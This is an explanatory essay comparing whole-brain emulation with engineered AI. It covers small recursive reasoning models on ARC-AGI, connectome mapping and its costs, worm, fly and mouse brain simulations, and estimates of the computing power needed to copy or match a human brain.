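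An outer loop feeds the model's answer back in for revision. One round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass. But ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from memorising how to solve the specific puzzles in the test. HRM trains on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, though not on the puzzle's answer. When the researchers trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent. It identifies each puzzle by a code from its training, so it can't attempt a new one without further training.

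Later work supports the same conclusion. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, kept HRM's repeated revision but replaced its two modules with a single network of about 7 million weights. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards. The model shares some of HRM's limits. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy falls to zero when it is given a blank or random puzzle code, and that voting among 1,000 attempts adds almost 11 points to its score. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports raising HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5 to 96.9 per cent, and treats the split into two modules as irrelevant to its analysis.

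HRM therefore shows that a small network can do well by repeatedly revising its answers. The revision itself could count as brain-like, since the cortex has many feedback connections. But the feature Sapient presented as the link to the brain contributed little, and a simpler model did better without it. Large general-purpose models now score well above both models on ARC-AGI-1.

Monty has had no comparable outside test. According to Thousand Brains Project's *tbp.monty*, the project began at Numenta and is now an independent non-profit with some funding from the Gates Foundation. In Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins set out plans to expand its community, build a platform for developers and add capabilities in 2026. Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) reports better modelling of objects made from other objects, a working prototype in a physics simulator, and a collection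 of code for ultrasound. These address some of the gaps Leadholm and colleagues listed, but they are early steps in perception and movement, still far from language or planning.

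## What a brain emulation requires and how far the work has come

If Hanson is right, people who want to copy a brain need to measure the tissue that runs the neocortex's algorithm, but don't need to know the algorithm itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how well anyone can do this, and describes the work as a pipeline. Researchers record neurons in a living animal, then kill the animal and map how its neurons connect. Finally they build a model that fits both sets of data and test whether it behaves as the animal did.

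*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists the minimum requirements for a model to count as a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish types of cell and simulate activity on the timescale of individual spikes. It may treat each neuron as a single point with no branches. A model that meets this minimum may still be a poor copy, because the requirements don't cover how closely its predictions match the animal.

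### Recording a living brain

A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly or how quickly each cell responds, so modellers also need recordings. Electrodes detect spikes to the millisecond, but even the best probes pick up only hundreds to a few thousand neurons along their path. The main alternative is calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when this happens and film the glow through a microscope. This can cover a million cells at once, but for many neurons the glow changes too slowly to show individual spikes. Proteins that respond to voltage are fast enough but much fainter. One team used them to record about 300 neurons in a mouse's cortex 400 times a second for just over 20 minutes.

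Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously while telling individual cells apart. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm's nervous system is tiny, but its movement makes recording difficult. Schons writes in his essay for Asimov Press that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and that no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes. Fruit flies have air-filled breathing tubes that scatter the light used for imaging, and in mice, microscopes can distinguish cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain.

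The largest mouse recording covered a million neurons in the cortex, twice a second. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 measurements per second from each of the brain's 70 million neurons. The two rates are

1,000,000 × 2 = 2 million measurements per second

70,000,000 × 200 = 14 billion measurements per second

The best recording therefore falls short by a factor of 7,000. The main obstacle is that tissue scatters light, so better cameras won't close the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that modellers of mammal brains will have to infer most neurons' activity from the neurons' structure and chemistry. They would first have to learn to do this in fish and flies, where they can check their inferences.

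Even a complete recording of neural activity would not always show which neurons influence which. If two neurons tend to fire together, one may drive the other or both may respond to a third. To tell these cases apart, researchers give neurons a light-sensitive protein, activate them with a flash of light and see which others respond. Randi and colleagues did this in the worm in 2023 and measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because neurons also influenced one another through chemicals released outside synapses.

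### From slices to a wiring diagram

Nearly every connectome so far comes from electron microscopy. Researchers harden the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each section with a beam of electrons. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from one section to the next. Visible light doesn't work for ordinary tissue because it blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many of the structures that matter are ten or twenty times smaller.

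The largest wiring map of mammalian brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and was made by the MICrONS project. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, more than 150 scientists spent seven years on it, cut the tissue into 25,000 layers and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse watched films, which makes the data far more useful to modellers than wiring alone.

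Tracing is now mostly automatic. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* quotes an interview in which Michał Januszewski of Google Research explained the steps. A generative model first fills in the thin gaps where the tissue was cut into blocks. Another model then works outwards through the space inside each cell's membrane until it has filled the whole neuron. It can split one neuron into several pieces or merge two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors. Correcting a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is much larger, can take 40 hours or more. By January 2025, people had corrected only about 1,700 axons in the MICrONS sample.

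In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, which automates much of this checking. It was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already verified. Before joining two fragments, it scores how realistic the combined shape would be, so it rejects many of the mistakes that a person would otherwise have to catch. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

Expansion microscopy makes it possible to use light instead of electrons. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then make it swell so that everything in the tissue moves apart evenly. The finest detail that the microscope can show is then

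effective resolution = the microscope's own resolution ÷ the expansion factor

A method called LICONN expands tissue about 16 times and resolves details roughly 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth. That was enough to trace the neurons in a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, which took 6.5 hours to image. Researchers can also attach coloured labels to chosen proteins in expanded tissue, whereas electron microscopes produce grey images with very little chemical information.

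E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses such labels to make neurons easier to tell apart. It puts genes for 18 different proteins into harmless viruses, and each neuron ends up making its own combination of the proteins. If each protein is simply present or absent, the number of possible barcodes is

2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143

A mouse has far more neurons than that, but the software mainly needs to tell neighbouring neurons apart. If it finds the same barcode on both sides of a damaged patch, it can join the fragments across a gap of hundreds of micrometres. In a test on mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did. The test covered about 1/46,000 of a mouse brain.

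Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The first, a composite of several worms, took 15 years and was published in 1986. Researchers have since mapped about ten worms individually and, in 2024, the brain of a female fruit fly. In September 2026, scientists from the Janelia Research Campus, Google and Cambridge published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in the journal *Cell*. The map has more than 166,000 neurons (Libertad Digital, *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca*, 2026), all from one animal (Janelia Research Campus, *Male CNS Connectome*), and took about four years to make (The New Indian Express, *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*). Janelia is now applying the same methods to two transparent fish, the larval zebrafish and the adult *Danionella*.

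One or two maps can't show what is typical of a species. In worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between individuals. The two fly maps also differ, partly because of sex. Researchers found 289 neurons only in the male and 71 only in the female. Faster scanning would help separate sex differences from individual variation. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the female fly's connectome, now leads an effort to bring connectome technology to more biologists (The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026)).

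### The price of a mouse connectome and a human one

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome could take 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. When Schons read this estimate at the time, he thought the idea of emulation was absurd. In his essay for Asimov Press, he now puts the cost at $100 million and the time at about five years.

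He bases the new figure on expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. PATHFINDER alone would not be enough. If it cut Wellcome's proofreading costs by a factor of 80, they would still come to

$7 billion ÷ 80 ≈ $90 million

$21 billion ÷ 80 ≈ $260 million

Proofreading alone would then cost either nearly all of Schons's budget or more than twice that budget. His figure is therefore achievable only if barcodes or better software remove most of the remaining errors. Later in the same essay, he gives a more cautious estimate of low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse connectome and tens of millions for later ones. Even this assumes that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic.

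His hopes for cheaper imaging look more realistic. At the speed of the LICONN test, one light microscope would need about 340 years to image a mouse brain, so 68 of them could finish in five. A different light microscope for expanded tissue costs at most $250,000. If LICONN's microscopes cost the same, 68 would cost at most $17 million. Even with staff, chemicals and data storage, the total could be well below Wellcome's.

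These are all projections. When Wellcome and Schons made their estimates, nobody had scanned a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace its connections, and the largest projects under way aimed for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain.

A human brain is much larger again. To scale up Wellcome's figures for imaging, one has to make several assumptions:

1. A mouse brain has a volume of 460 cubic millimetres and a human brain 1.2 million.
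2. Both scans have the same resolution, so time and cost rise in proportion to volume.
3. A mouse takes 20 microscopes five years, or 100 microscope-years, and costs $200 million to $300 million to image.
4. Microscopes become no faster or cheaper, and nobody gets a discount for buying thousands.
5. No tissue is lost, and the microscopes never stop.

The calculation is then

1,200,000 ÷ 460 ≈ 2,600

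100 × 2,600 = 260,000 microscope-years

$200 million to $300 million × 2,600 = $520 billion to $780 billion

Finishing a human connectome in ten years would require 26,000 electron microscopes, and proofreading would cost extra. Scaling Schons's figure of $100 million for the entire mouse connectome by brain volume gives $260 billion for the human one. Schons multiplies by only 1,000, which is close to the ratio of neurons, and gets about $100 billion. Volume is the better guide to the cost of imaging because a microscope has to cover all of the tissue, however many cells are in it.

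The fourth assumption is surely too pessimistic for a project that would start decades from now. But the third may be too optimistic. A team led by the Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, plans to use two microscopes with 91 beams each to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years. That is one microscope-year per cubic millimetre, which would mean 460 for a mouse and 1.2 million for a person. (Zanichelli and colleagues write that 40 to 50 such microscopes could scan a mouse in five years, but at this rate it would take 92.)

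Storing the images at a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per point would take about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and more than two thousand times as much for a human brain. The later edition gives half these amounts. Electron microscope images can be compressed by a factor of up to 128 without making neurons harder to trace, so storage, though expensive, is probably not a fundamental obstacle.

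### What a map of the wiring leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram, which might show that one neuron has 20 synapses onto another, would reveal little about what those synapses do. Their effect depends on which transmitter the first cell releases and which receptors the second cell has. Modellers also need to know which ion channels each cell has, since these determine how easily it fires. Electron microscopes show almost none of this. Expansion microscopy can help. One team used it to see more than 20 kinds of protein in the same piece of mouse brain, but nobody knows how many kinds an emulation needs.

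Chemicals that act over longer distances are harder still. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, and researchers have found 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor it activates. Mouse brains contain between 500 and 850 peptides, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides. Only a handful of these chemicals have sensors that show where and when they act in a living brain.

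The most difficult thing to measure is plasticity, because it's a process and a scan records a single moment. Let w be the strength of a synapse. A plasticity rule F gives its strength after some experience:

w(after) = w(before) + F(w(before), the activity of both cells, the chemicals present)

To work out F, a researcher needs to know a synapse's strength at two times and what happened in between. But every method that can resolve all of a brain's synapses destroys the brain, so nobody can scan a mouse, teach it something and scan it again.

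To see how learning changes the brain, researchers could scan trained and untrained animals and compare the averages. This might reveal large changes, but individual brains differ so much that it could easily miss the effects of a single lesson. Researchers can also watch synapses in a living mouse through a glass window in its skull, though only near the surface and a small fraction at a time. The most direct method is to stimulate pairs of neurons in a slice of tissue and measure how the connection between them changes. Such experiments have shown that some synapses grow stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after.

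This last method offers supporters of emulation some hope, because a rule probably belongs to a type of synapse, not to each individual synapse. Researchers could therefore learn the rule from other animals and apply it to the brain they had scanned. They would have to learn the rule for every type that matters, with the right chemicals present and for as long as the changes take. So far, the longest recordings from any animal that Zanichelli and colleagues studied cover less than a hundredth of its life. They found no substantial data on plasticity in larval zebrafish, perhaps the most convenient vertebrate for this work.

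Builders who didn't know the rules could still run the model with every synapse fixed at the strength it had in the scan. This frozen emulation could not learn. A frozen copy of a chemist might remember her training and answer questions about it. It could keep a thought in mind while the neurons involved stayed active, but by the next day it would not remember the conversation. It might also think poorly, because some synapses change within fractions of a second and ordinary thought may depend on those changes.

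Opinions differ on whether a brain emulation must include plasticity, the brain's ability to change as it learns. The minimum requirements in the later edition from Zanichelli and colleagues don't include it, so a model that never changes could meet them. Schons, in his own essay, says any viable emulation must have plasticity. A "digital twin" of a brain, a newer term, would have to keep the original's ability to learn and adapt, according to IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026). An emulation would probably have to meet Schons's stricter standard to count as AGI.

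### Worms, flies and mice in software

The most complete model of a worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. Its 136 detailed neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, control a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body sends sensory signals back to the neurons, whereas in OpenWorm, an older project, signals went only from the neurons to the muscles. BAAIWorm zigzags towards food as a real worm does, and the pattern of correlations between its neurons' activity is close to that recorded in real worms.

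But the model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only this one behaviour. Real worms also sleep, search for mates and learn which smells to avoid. Zhao and colleagues checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical measurements and assigned values to the rest by grouping similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled the worm's. Different settings could give equally good results, so the match doesn't prove that the model works the way the worm does. No existing worm model includes neuropeptides, even though Randi's experiments suggest that they carry some of the worm's fast signals.

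A purely statistical approach also has limits. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps, or roughly 15 seconds. The researchers estimated, based on how errors fell as they added data, that predicting 180 steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The fruit fly offers a better test of what wiring can do alone, because its connectome is nearly complete and modellers have comparatively little other data. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of about 127,400 of the fly brain's 140,000 neurons. Each is a simple unit that adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

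wᵢⱼ = W × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses in the connectome, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other cells or −1 if it inhibits them. W is the same for the whole brain and was the only value the team had to fit. They chose it so that strong input from the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

With this one adjustment, the model agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results. It correctly predicted which neurons were necessary for feeding and for grooming the antennae, and it showed that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. This is the best evidence so far that a connectome and very simple simulated neurons can predict much of what a circuit does. It supports Hanson's claim that a model can omit most of what happens inside a cell, at least for short chains of neurons from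 a sense organ to a muscle.

The omissions are large, though. The model's neurons are silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them, while a real brain is active all the time. It has no electrical junctions between cells, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited their targets. It is also a frozen model without a body, so it can't fly, court a mate or remember where it found sugar. By the 2025 report's first definition it even covers the whole brain, since it has 91 per cent of the neurons and the threshold was 90. The later edition raised the threshold to 95. (Shiu is one of the report's five authors, and so is Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the mouse model described below.)

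Lappalainen and colleagues found another way to fill in missing values. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons from maps of the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect movement in film clips. Many of its neurons then responded to the same directions of movement as their counterparts in real flies, even though the team hadn't trained it on recordings of neurons. When they scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the resemblance disappeared. This shows that wiring carries a lot of information, but the researchers also had to know what the circuit was for. That requirement supports Byrnes, who expects people to have to understand a circuit's purpose before they can copy it.

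Other teams have made detailed virtual bodies for flies. One of these bodies walks, flies and avoids the walls of a winding trench. But its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained by imitation and by trial and error, so its lifelike movements are not evidence of how well anyone can emulate a fly's brain.

Models of the mouse brain are bigger, but their wiring is mostly guesswork. The Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Arkhipov calls it "a technical milestone", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The team hopes to use the simulation to study how seizures and other disorders spread.

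The model doesn't reproduce any actual mouse, because no mouse's whole cortex has been mapped. The team drew on databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions, which combine data from many animals and don't show which cell connects to which. The model also leaves out six-sevenths of a mouse's neurons, most of them in the cerebellum. Its neurons average about 2,600 synapses each, compared with roughly 4,400 in the MICrONS sample. A simulated seizure may still spread realistically if its spread depends on general patterns of connection, but the model would lack any particular mouse's memories.

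A smaller Allen Institute model shows how such gaps can go unnoticed. It represented a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons. In 2020, the team reported that the neurons' firing rates and preferred directions of movement were similar to those in recordings. But in 2023, a study of the same model found that the flow of electrical currents through the layers of the cortex didn't match recordings. To fix this, the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other regions.

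Researchers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex says "we can't make simulations of the brain" itself. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has run a spiking network as large as the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. A group at Fudan University in China has simulated 86 billion neurons, but it had to estimate their connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which is far too coarse to show single cells.

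### Measurement as the limit

In a 2026 review, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that the fidelity of a digital brain depends on how finely, completely and often researchers can measure the real one. They therefore propose ranking models by the biological data behind them rather than by neuron count, as The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* explains. By that measure, a model of a few hundred well-measured worm neurons could rank above one with 86 billion guessed connections.

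Zhang and colleagues write about digital twins, which represent a particular living person and change as that person does. Electron microscopy can't supply the updates, because the person would have to be dead. They expect builders to combine detailed maps of small samples with statistics about larger areas and MRI scans of the whole brain. This part of the argument applies less to classic emulation, which copies a brain as it was at death and doesn't need repeated measurements of that brain. But the builder still needs repeated measurements of other brains to learn the rules of plasticity. The rest of the argument applies to both digital twins and classic emulation, and the 2025 report supports it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the report's short summary for general readers, names experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier.

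In November 2026 a group at Stanford announced plans for a digital twin of the human brain. The group would train the model on data to be collected over five years, and there are already doubts about whether this is feasible and what it would be useful for (The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026)). A trained model of this kind can be useful without being an emulation. For example, in 2025 Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice, and it predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films. The network didn't use a connectome, and its internal steps needn't resemble the brain's.

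The 2025 report proposes starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In these animals, researchers can collect wiring, chemistry and activity data from the same individual, then remove one kind of data at a time and see how much worse the model becomes. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has started on the data collection. It recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish, scanned the same fish with an electron microscope, and was still correcting the traced neurons when Schons described the project in early 2026.

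## How much computing a copy needs compared with an equivalent

Even with a complete scan and the right rules for every cell, an emulation would need a computer fast enough to run it. Estimates of the speed required differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. Some cover the computing needed to simulate the brain's neurons and synapses, as an emulation must. Others cover the computing needed to do the same tasks as the brain by any method, which is all engineered AI has to do. Both kinds of estimate use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication.

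### Simulating the parts

The cost of simulating a brain is roughly

FLOP/s = steps per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

Zanichelli and colleagues consider a simple model and a more detailed one. In the simple model, neurons work like those in Shiu's fly model, and each synapse delivers a pulse of current with a fixed shape. In the detailed model, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and synapses weaken with use and then recover. Such simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per simulated second.

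*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, puts the detailed model of a human brain at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. An AI model helped with the memo and wrote most of the appendices, which contain the calculation, so the arithmetic needs checking. The memo assumes 86 billion neurons that take 345 operations per step and 170 trillion synapses that take 8:

neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10⁴ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

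synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is correct and close to the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a human brain in their summary. Synapses account for 98 per cent of the total, so using simpler neurons saves very little computing. If the simple model's synapses took four operations per step (a guess, for illustration), the model would still need about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

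Both models leave out long-term plasticity, so either would be a frozen emulation. The memo's author expects that adding plasticity would roughly double the computing and memory needed.

### Why memory becomes the limit

The Nvidia H100 is a graphics processor (GPU) that many AI companies use. Zanichelli and colleagues note that 100,000 of them could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ each. At that speed the detailed model would need

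1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 14,000 GPUs

But an H100 reaches this speed only with circuits that multiply large, dense matrices. The memo's author argues that a simulated brain can't use them, because its connections are sparse and its spikes irregular. The chip's general-purpose circuits manage about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which gives

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 209,000 GPUs

The higher figure is more realistic. Although the Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons used 14,000 GPUs and much simpler neurons, it took about two minutes to simulate one second, according to the memo.

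Even 209,000 GPUs would be enough only if data reached the processors in time. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model takes up

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 16 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 2.7 petabytes. (The memo's separate estimate of the information in a wiring diagram, 100 bits per synapse, comes to about 2 petabytes.) An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 34,000 of them could store the model. But a program that updates every synapse at every step has to read all of this 10,000 times a second:

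2.7 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁴ = 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second

An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so the simulation would need nine million GPUs, and their processors would be idle most of the time.

The gap between processing speed and bandwidth has been widening. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, these rates multiply processing speed by 243, memory bandwidth by about 10 and bandwidth between chips by about 5.

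Programmers can avoid most of the reading by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This is called event-driven simulation. Each update is more complicated, at about 100 operations, because the program has to work out how the synapse has changed since the last spike. But if neurons fire once a second on average, the synapses need only

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Updating the neurons still takes 3.0 × 10¹⁷, so the total is about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, or 44 times less than before. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the detailed model's requirements fall by "several orders of magnitude", but on these figures they can't fall by more than a factor of 47, because the neurons still need updating at every step.

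Storage then becomes the main limit, since the computer has to store even inactive synapses. A simulated brain whose synapses never change would still need 34,000 GPUs, and one with plasticity would need about twice as many. The memo's central estimate is lower, at 20,000 GPUs and $40,000 an hour, because it assumes less precise numbers and leaves out many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a simulated brain would still work without those synapses, and they may hold some of the person's memories.

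The memo also treats bandwidth as no longer a problem, which seems too optimistic. GPUs read scattered data at only 10 to 30 per cent of their full speed, so by the memo's figures, just reading the data would take 12,000 to 36,000 GPUs.

Clusters of this size already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues cite one with 100,000 H100s, built by the AI company xAI. If the detailed model includes everything that matters, a lack of computing power is not what prevents people from emulating a human brain.

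### Doing the same tasks

The best-known estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities comes from Carlsmith's (2020) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how much computing would be enough, given the right software, for any cognitive task a human brain can do.

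His main method starts from the brain's parts but simplifies them heavily. It counts the spikes that reach synapses and ignores the time in between:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike

low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

Firing rates are low mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. One operation per spike may be enough because a program can represent a spike's effect on the receiving cell's voltage as one addition. The allowance of 100 operations leaves room for complications, such as how this effect builds up and fades.

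A program must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith cites counts of 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s for a simple model neuron and about a million for one with realistic ion channels. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the simple model and 10¹⁷ with the realistic one, both still within his range. He thinks the computing needed for learning could plausibly fit within that range too.

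Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. His uncertainty is therefore much wider than the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He also compares this range with estimates from other methods. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain, getting about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

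Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 1998, which Carlsmith quotes. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom's method gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. It assumes a rate of 100 signals per second, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. At one signal per second, the same method would give 2.5 × 10¹⁵, close to Carlsmith's central figure.

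Carlsmith compares his method to studying an old steel bridge to find out how many bricks a new one would need. One might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer builder might still manage with fewer. His figure is therefore a budget that would probably be sufficient, not the minimum for engineered AI, which can use methods unlike the brain's.

### What the ratio means

Dividing the cost of the detailed simulation by Carlsmith's central figure gives

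1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 14,000

His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives ratios from 1.4 million down to 140. But most of the gap comes from how the simulation is programmed. The ordinary version updates a synapse 10,000 times a second, while Carlsmith counts at most one spike in that time. With event-driven simulation, the ratio falls to

3.2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 320

and to only about 3 if one uses the top of his range. So these figures don't show that a copy must cost thousands of times more than an equivalent.

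The gap would be far larger if an emulation needed chemical detail. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates rise from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking network to 10²⁵ for a model that includes the brain's metabolites. Most people at their workshop expected the necessary detail to fall between these levels, so a copy could need from a thousand to ten billion times Carlsmith's central figure.

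If computing were the only obstacle, the copy would arrive years after the equivalent. With processing speed tripling every two years, chips take about 17 years to become 14,000 times faster and about 10 years to become 320 times faster. But companies already have enough hardware for the equivalent and probably for the detailed copy, so these figures don't show which will come first. The difference in computing has more effect on how quickly each group can learn from its mistakes. Fifteen H100s can supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s even without their matrix circuits, whereas one simulated brain would occupy tens of thousands. An engineering team could therefore run many experiments for the price of one attempt at an emulation.

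Training reduces the engineered equivalent's advantage. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. An emulation wouldn't need such training, but its builders would have to fit the model to biological data. Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much computing that would take.

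### Imitating a single neuron

Some researchers think both kinds of estimate are too low because a neuron is more complicated than the simple models suggest. The main evidence comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London's *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021). They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes to the millisecond.

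An accurate imitation needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let in much more current when the dendrite around them is already active. When the researchers removed the current from these receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith puts the cost of the seven-layer network at about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons this comes to

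2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

or two million times his central figure. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, concluded that people would otherwise be likely to underestimate the computing power of animal brains. Human neurons may be even more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitate human neurons from layers 2 and 3 less accurately than the corresponding rat neurons.

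A system can be hard to predict without doing much useful computing. As Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Similarly, in a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, the dendrites and cell body have complicated electrical behaviour, but researchers think these parts carry out logarithms, multiplication and addition, which a program can do directly.

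The size of the network is also only an upper limit, since a smaller network might work as well. Carlsmith lists a 2018 study by Ujfalussy and colleagues in which a much simpler model predicted the voltage of a different simulated pyramidal cell with over 90 per cent accuracy. Their input resembled the activity in a living brain, while Beniaguev and colleagues used random patterns. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that some of a neuron's complexity may appear mainly in conditions that are rare in a living brain.

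Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy, gave another reason to expect that modeling dendrites adds little computing. Dendrites form a tree, so each branch can process only the inputs that reach it. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron without branches takes 1,010 operations to combine 1,000 inputs, and one with ten active branches takes 1,120. This argument is weaker if a program has to update the branches every millisecond, even when few spikes arrive, because the computing needed could then be hundreds of times higher than an estimate based on spikes.

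Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real pyramidal neuron a task that their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do much more useful work than the simple models assume. Until then, the study mainly shows that neurons are hard to copy at this level of precision, so it should raise estimates of the computing needed for emulation more than for engineered AI.

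### Whether brain estimates can date AI

Moravec and Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when machines would match it. Carlsmith gives the basic objection that a fast enough computer still needs the right software. His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to answer it by also estimating the computing needed for training, which produces software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Her approach, known as "biological anchors", uses his figures as one input.

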